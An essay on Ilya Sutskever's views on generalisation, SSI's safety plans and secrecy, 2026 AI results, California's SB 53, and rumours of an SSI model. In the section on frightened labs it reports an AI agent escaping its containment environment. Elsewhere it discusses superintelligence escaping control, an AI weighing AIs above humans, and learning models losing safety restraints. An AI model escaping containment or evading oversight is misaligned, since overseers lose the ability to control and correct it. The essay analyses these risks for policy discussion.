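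Part of the difference may lie in how people judge their own progress. In the simplest form of RL, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a grade, and it learns nothing until then. A value function estimates how well an attempt is going while it is still under way. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, without having to finish the game. Similarly, a model that gives up on a line of proof after a thousand steps could learn immediately not to try it again. Patel cited a paper by the Chinese lab DeepSeek to suggest that such estimates may be hard to learn for long chains of reasoning. Sutskever replied that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning".

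He thought emotions might do this job in people. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man still spoke well and solved puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever said that emotions are simple, and that this may be why they are useful in so many situations.

Sutskever said that anything a model can do with a value function it can also do without one, "just more slowly". A value function would make RL more efficient, but it would not close the gap in generalisation. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) therefore overstates his position when it gives emotions a crucial role in his theory.

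#### Why people learn faster

Sutskever argued that people probably just have "better machine learning, period" if they can quickly and reliably learn even mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He accepted that evolution largely explains why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years.

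That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Mathematics is new, but people may do it with much older abilities, such as tracking objects or imagining a space. Sutskever himself raised the possibility that human neurons do more computation than researchers think. In that case, matching human learning could take far more computing power, even with the right idea. He said he had opinions about the principle behind human learning but could not discuss them freely.

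#### A fast learner, within 5 to 20 years

This also changed what he meant by superintelligence. He complained that the term AGI suggests a machine that can already do everything, which no person can. People know little and keep learning on the job, which AI researchers call continual learning. He imagined a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that is very eager but doesn't know much and goes off to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel pointed out that copies of this system could learn every job in the economy at once and pool what they learned. The pooled system would be superintelligent in practice even if it never improved its own design. Sutskever agreed that very rapid economic growth was possible. He has also changed his mind about how much of this the public should see early, which is relevant to SSI's release plans.

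Sutskever estimated that a system that learns as well as a person, and goes on to surpass people, would arrive in "5 to 20" years, which is between late 2030 and late 2045 counting from the interview. He expected other companies' current approach to make some progress and then "peter out", though he thought those companies could still earn enormous revenues.

### The replies

Three days after the interview, Sutskever clarified his position on X. He wrote that scaling the current approach would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder described this as walking back his comments. The clarification is hard to reconcile with his phrase "peter out", but he had also said in the interview that the current approach would continue to improve. The clarified claim is easier to defend and harder to test, because something could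 still be missing after almost any amount of progress.

The most awkward reply came from Vinyals, his old co-author and by then one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project. When Google released Gemini 3 a week before the interview, Vinyals credited its gains to better pre-training as well as better later training, and rejected the idea that scaling was over. Sutskever acknowledged in the interview that Gemini's developers seemed to have found a way to get more out of pre-training. This is compatible with his argument, since he had always said that pre-training would end "as we know it", which leaves room for improved versions of it. Still, Gemini 3's gains suggested that the old method could be improved further than the talk of peak data implied.

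Another reply, *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, criticizes him for talking as though someone would certainly build such systems while admitting that nobody knows how. The criticism is fair, because human learning shows that fast learning is physically possible, but it doesn't follow that a small lab will find out how within 20 years. Reporters have not explained how either. 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, describes him as favouring a brain-like learning mechanism with internal feedback, which is about as much as anyone could gather from the interview.

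### The evidence of 2026

A year later, AI had produced results that few people would expect from a method in decline. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* reported on a proof that human experts had managed to understand. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, an 1859 conjecture that tightly limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September.

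The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day using several checking programs.

These results show that progress has continued, contrary to what some might have inferred from Sutskever's argument, but they do not show that bigger pre-training was responsible. Producing a proof of that length takes a huge amount of computation at the time of answering, and a model that can keep working on a long task. Sutskever listed both in 2024 among the successors to pre-training. Mathematics also suits RL unusually well, because a program like Lean can grade an attempt without human help. We cannot tell from the proof alone how much of Claude's ability came from these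 methods and how much from better pre-training.

The proof does count against the comparison of models to students who have merely memorised their exercises, since no training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Claude had help. Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to the article. Choosing a promising direction is the sort of judgement Sutskever thought models lacked. His main complaint is about how much practice a model needs to learn something, which even the hardest proof doesn't measure.

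His complaint about unreliability is easier to check. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

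The strange unreliability that Sutskever described in 2024 had not gone away, but the drop of about ten points looks worse than it is. A model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time, even if its mistakes are random. Some of the drop therefore comes from requiring four correct answers in a row, and careful people would lose points under the same rule. Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general.

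Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. This limits one of the successors to pre-training, but the weakness Sutskever described was in programming. On text, the gap between models and people has narrowed or closed. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 common-sense and trick questions, has a human baseline of 83.7%, based on only nine people. Its makers reported that Claude Fable, then the top model, scored 81.9%, and they have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model they tested.

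Both exams put single questions to a finished model, so neither tests how fast it can learn. To measure learning speed, researchers would have to give a model and a person the same ten hours of practice at something new, then compare how well each performed afterwards and how much each retained. If a model matched people on a wide range of such tasks before late 2030, Sutskever's forecast would have been too cautious. If it did so through more training of the current kind, that would also undermine his case for a new approach.

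## What SSI means by safety and what outsiders can check

Sutskever told Bloomberg in June 2024 that by "safe" SSI meant "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to "trust and safety", which GZERO Media explains is the usual name for content moderation teams at internet companies. SSI is therefore concerned with catastrophe, not with problems such as chatbots insulting people. Bloomberg also reported that SSI wanted to engineer safety into the system itself instead of adding guardrails afterwards.

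RESI, a separate non-profit institute, says developers would engineer safety into a system by specifying safety properties in advance and achieving them with mechanisms whose guarantees they can analyse before anyone uses it. Several of RESI's founders come from cryptography, and they argue that testing can find failures but cannot show that a whole class of failures is absent. SSI has not published any safety properties or guarantees of this kind.

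The nuclear comparison fits the scale of the possible harm better than the safety methods. Engineers understand reactor physics well enough to calculate when a chain reaction will run away, and regulators license and inspect the plants. Nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligence, and the founders did not propose an inspector. Sutskever had used the comparison before. *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, a transcript with comments, notes that he said little about controlling a superintelligence beyond an analogy with preventing a meltdown.

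Sutskever came closer to a technical account in the Patel interview of November 2025. He suggested that alignment is difficult because a system's ability to learn human values is fragile, and so is its ability to pursue them. He asked whether both were cases of unreliable generalisation. If they are, research that makes models generalise better would also make them safer, which might be why the founders treat safety and capabilities as one job. He admitted that nobody could yet say what much better generalisation would do. The reasoning also has a gap, because a system could generalise very well about human values without adopting them, just as a con artist can understand very well what his victims want and still cheat them.

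### An AI that cares about sentient life

Sutskever thinks the industry has fixed on self-improving AI for lack of other ideas. He would prefer an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life", and he argued that this may be easier to build than one that cares only about people. His argument assumes that the AI will itself be sentient, and that empathy, including human empathy for animals, emerges because brains efficiently use the same circuits to model themselves and others. An AI that worked the same way would tend to care about other sentient beings, and to care only about humans it would have to exclude other AIs like itself.

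He gave no argument for the first premise, and the second is only slightly reassuring. He conceded that human empathy for animals may not be big enough. People kill billions of chickens a year for food, and an AI that cared about people only as much as people care about chickens would not be safe.

Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, trillions or even quadrillions of them. If an AI gave equal weight to 8 billion people and 10 trillion AIs, people would account for less than 0.1% of its concern. It could sacrifice all of them for a small benefit to the AIs and still be aligned as intended. Sutskever agreed that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion, but argued that it belonged on a short list that companies could consult when the time came. He later widened the aim to caring for sentient life, caring for people, being democratic, or some combination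 of these. In its July 2026 press release with NVIDIA, SSI promises a "robustly aligned" AI but doesn't specify what it would be aligned to.

Sutskever also hasn't publicly explained how a developer would instil such care. Humans show that reliable high-level desires are possible, but he finds it mysterious how evolution produced them. A gene could plausibly link a pleasant smell to a reward, but people also care about their social standing, which no sense organ detects and which the brain has to work out from many clues. He considered whether evolution ties such desires to a fixed location in the brain, and rejected the idea because children who lose half their brain still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half.

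### A cap on power

"The whole problem is the power," said Sutskever, who imagined AIs running on computers the size of a continent. He said that even a sensible aim, such as care for sentient life, could have results people dislike if a sufficiently powerful system pursued it single-mindedly. He therefore thought it would help to cap the power of the strongest systems, perhaps by agreement, though he was not sure how. As an alternative, he suggested not building a reinforcement learning agent in the usual sense, since people tire of one reward and move on to another. He also suggested making many narrow superintelligences.

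Patel's point about pooled learning is a problem for any cap of this kind, because limiting each copy does little to limit what all the copies can do together.

A year later, on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Altman and Brockman made a more detailed proposal. They called on AI labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence can exceed people, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike the ceiling Sutskever described, these limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each threshold.

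They also suggested a measure, perplexity, which they called their "closest approximation of model IQ". It is calculated from the same loss that researchers track during pre-training:

perplexity = eᴸ

Here L is the average loss per token, and lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

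This measure suits today's models but could miss the system Sutskever wants to build. His "superintelligent 15-year-old" might predict text no better than a current model when tested and be far more capable a month later. OpenAI's leaders would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, which would guard better against such a learner than the score alone. But their proposal has the same gaps as Sutskever's cap. As Constantin notes, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

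### Frightened labs and merged minds

Sutskever expects some of the missing cooperation to come about because people will fear powerful AI. He said today's AI makes so many mistakes that it doesn't feel powerful, even to most of the people who build it. Once it does, he predicted, companies will become "much more paranoid", governments and the public will want to act, and fierce rivals will work together on safety. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had taken a small first step toward this. He thought all the labs would eventually settle on roughly the same alignment strategy.

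OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 partly supports this. Constantin reports that in September the company paused work on its strongest models because an AI agent had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. Two months later its leaders asked for shared limits and said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", which is the usual reason such cooperation fails.

Patel saw a stronger reason to race, since the first company with a human-like learner could keep all the gains. Sutskever replied that rivals had always caught up and pushed prices down, and that companies would specialise because nobody would want to repeat another firm's costly learning. Patel answered that specialisation requires several companies to get the learner at about the same time. A company that gets it well ahead of the others has little reason to slow down for them.

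For the long run, Sutskever proposed that people become part AI through "Neuralink++", an advanced version of the brain implants made by Musk's company Neuralink, so that they would understand whatever the AI understood. He thought things could go well for quite some time if the first very powerful systems cared for sentient life, but that political arrangements don't last. He argued that if everyone had a personal AI that earned money, lobbied for its owner and sent back a short report, people would approve the reports and stop taking part in their own affairs.

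He said twice that he didn't like this solution, and Patel did not press him on it. A person linked to a much faster mind might understand everything it did and still be unable to change any of it. The link could also let the AI shape what the person wants.

### The straight shot becomes a "maybe"

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever said "maybe." He still saw merit in the plan because it lets a lab avoid the "rat race" of the market and the difficult trade-offs that come with it.

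He gave two reasons why SSI might change course. The practical one was that superintelligence might take a long time, and the other was that people need to see powerful AI to believe in it. He said that an essay about what AI will do is interesting, but watching an AI do it is "incomparable". Over the previous year he had come to place more importance on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance", and he said this might affect SSI's plans.

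Patel also made an engineering argument for gradual deployment. Aeroplanes crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are harder to find, mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. He could think of no technology that people had made safe mainly by thinking about it beforehand. Sutskever's own comparison, nuclear power, supports Patel's argument, because the industry changed its designs and training after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

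The argument depends on people surviving the failures they learn from. Investigators can study a crashed aeroplane, but a superintelligence that escaped human control might leave nobody able to correct it. That risk is a good reason not to release a dangerous system, but it does little to justify holding back weaker ones first. A lab that skips those earlier releases still has to make a first release, and will have less experience of how its systems fail.

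Sutskever narrowed the disagreement by replying that SSI would release its system gradually even on a straight shot, and that the only question was "what is the first thing that you get out of the door". After release, the system would learn by trial and error. This makes testing harder, because the model would keep changing after the lab had examined it. According to Globes, earlier attempts to keep training models while they were in use sometimes caused them to lose information or safety restraints. SSI would need to keep checking each copy for as long as that copy kept learning.

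Sutskever also left open how SSI would make money. When asked, he said that the company was focusing on research and that the answer "will reveal itself". SSI has not formally changed its plan, and its press release eight months later still describes it as a "straight-shot SSI lab" with one product.

### What the public record contains

SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration by 14 November 2026, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). No release was known by early December either. The founders have therefore kept their promise to sell nothing before reaching superintelligence, but outsiders have no system to test or research to criticise.

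A safety framework is a document in which a lab says which dangers it will test for and what results would make it stop. The founding statement on Safe Superintelligence's home page is not one, and there is no public sign that SSI has adopted one or invited independent safety testers. Nvidia saw some of the research, but it did so as a shareholder and supplier.

Sutskever said in the interview that SSI had made "quite good progress" over the past year. His other claims were more modest than the founding statement's claim that superintelligence is "within reach". He called SSI "an attempt" to find out whether some promising ideas were correct, and said its technical approach distinguished it from other labs. Outsiders cannot judge whether that approach is safer without knowing what it is.

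### What SB 53 would require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires some AI developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. As signed, it defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later rounds of training. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

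SSI may well cross the first threshold, 10²⁶ operations. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) gives a median forecast of 0.29 gigawatts for SSI's computing capacity in 2028. That would power about 200,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, which need roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training used a third of their combined capacity, SSI would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 17 days, or sooner with newer chips.

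SSI would still be far below the revenue threshold. Nvidia's or Alphabet's sales would count only if that company controlled SSI, because the law defines affiliates by control. SSI would therefore have the lighter set of duties. It would have to publish a report with each new frontier model it released and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It could not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish staff who reported serious dangers.

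Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and only they face the law's fines of up to $1 million per violation. SSI could thus train a superintelligence and use it internally without publishing anything. The public would not see any incident reports either, because the law exempts them from public records requests. The revenue test spares small companies paperwork, but it misses a lab that has a dangerous model before it has customers. SSI could be such a lab, since its "straight shot" plan is to build superintelligence before selling anything.

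### The case for secrecy and the case against

If SSI has an advantage, it is an idea, which a larger rival could copy and test on more chips. Sutskever told Patel that even a release that didn't reveal the method would show competitors that "something different is possible". Secrecy can also help safety, since less careful developers could use a published method for building fast learners.

If better generalisation improves both capabilities and alignment, SSI may be unable to publish its safety research without revealing how to build the system. That would be a reasonable argument for withholding papers, but not for withholding a safety framework, because SSI could say who can halt training, and on what evidence, without revealing how its models learn. It could also let independent testers see its work under a confidentiality agreement, much as it presumably did with Nvidia.

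Sutskever's own arguments support a case against secrecy. He thinks people will take AI's power seriously only when they see it, and that labs must "find some way to talk to each other". A lab that keeps its work secret does little to help with either. Outside researchers also can't find mistakes in safety work they have never seen, and a small team that agrees on its main idea is unlikely to find them all itself.

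FutureSearch puts the chance that SSI will show the public nothing before the end of 2028 at 42%. It gives a 30% chance that SSI will first show a research publication or demonstration, and a 21% chance that it will first offer a hosted model or a service for developers. These figures are judgements with little evidence behind them, and FutureSearch admits to struggling with SSI. It also dates the Patel interview to July 2026, eight months after the actual date, which makes Sutskever's softer position on releases look newer than it is.

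### The August 2026 rumour

In August 2026, an investor's remark led to detailed reports about a model that nobody had publicly identified. The investor was Gavin Baker, founder of Atreides Management, which Globes lists among SSI's backers. Early that month, he said on the podcast Invest Like the Best that SSI planned to launch its first model in August, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The podcast's episode notes list a segment on continual learning and sample efficiency but don't mention SSI. Baker may have had inside information, but he also stood to gain from excitement about the company.

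On 25 August, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, posted that he had just got access to a new model and that it would be the year's most important release. He did not name the model or its maker. Later that day, the AI commentator Andrew Curran wrote that a lab outside the top tier had made a breakthrough in continual learning. He said he knew little about the model and had only unverified rumours. 机器之心 concluded that the clues pointed to Sutskever, partly because Casado's firm had invested in SSI. That investment is weak evidence, because Andreessen Horowitz invests in many AI companies. The mention of continual learning is also weak evidence, because Sutskever had discussed the subject at length in public and anyone inventing a rumour about SSI would have thought of it.

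The next day, Globes reported that Baker expected a launch "by early next week". August ended on the following Monday, so this may be only his original forecast restated as a deadline. Unnamed experts claimed that people close to Sutskever were already testing the model. Globes also described a technical breakthrough in which the model updates its weights (its parameters) while it reads a document, but gave no documentary evidence or named source for this.

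Its most vivid evidence was a post by an unnamed University of Toronto researcher about an anonymous company's model that could supposedly draw on everything the researcher had written in 15 years. Even if the post was genuine and about SSI, it did not show that the model's weights had changed. A conventional model can give the same impression if it can search someone's writings or hold a very large amount of text in its temporary memory.

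August passed without a launch, so Baker was wrong about the date, but the plan he described may have existed and been delayed. Casado may have tried an impressive model, from SSI or from someone else. SSI has not commented, so outsiders can't settle either question. In August, FutureSearch estimated a 38% chance that SSI would make any public release or announcement in 2026. It cut that estimate to 8% after the launch failed to happen, and to 5% by mid-November.
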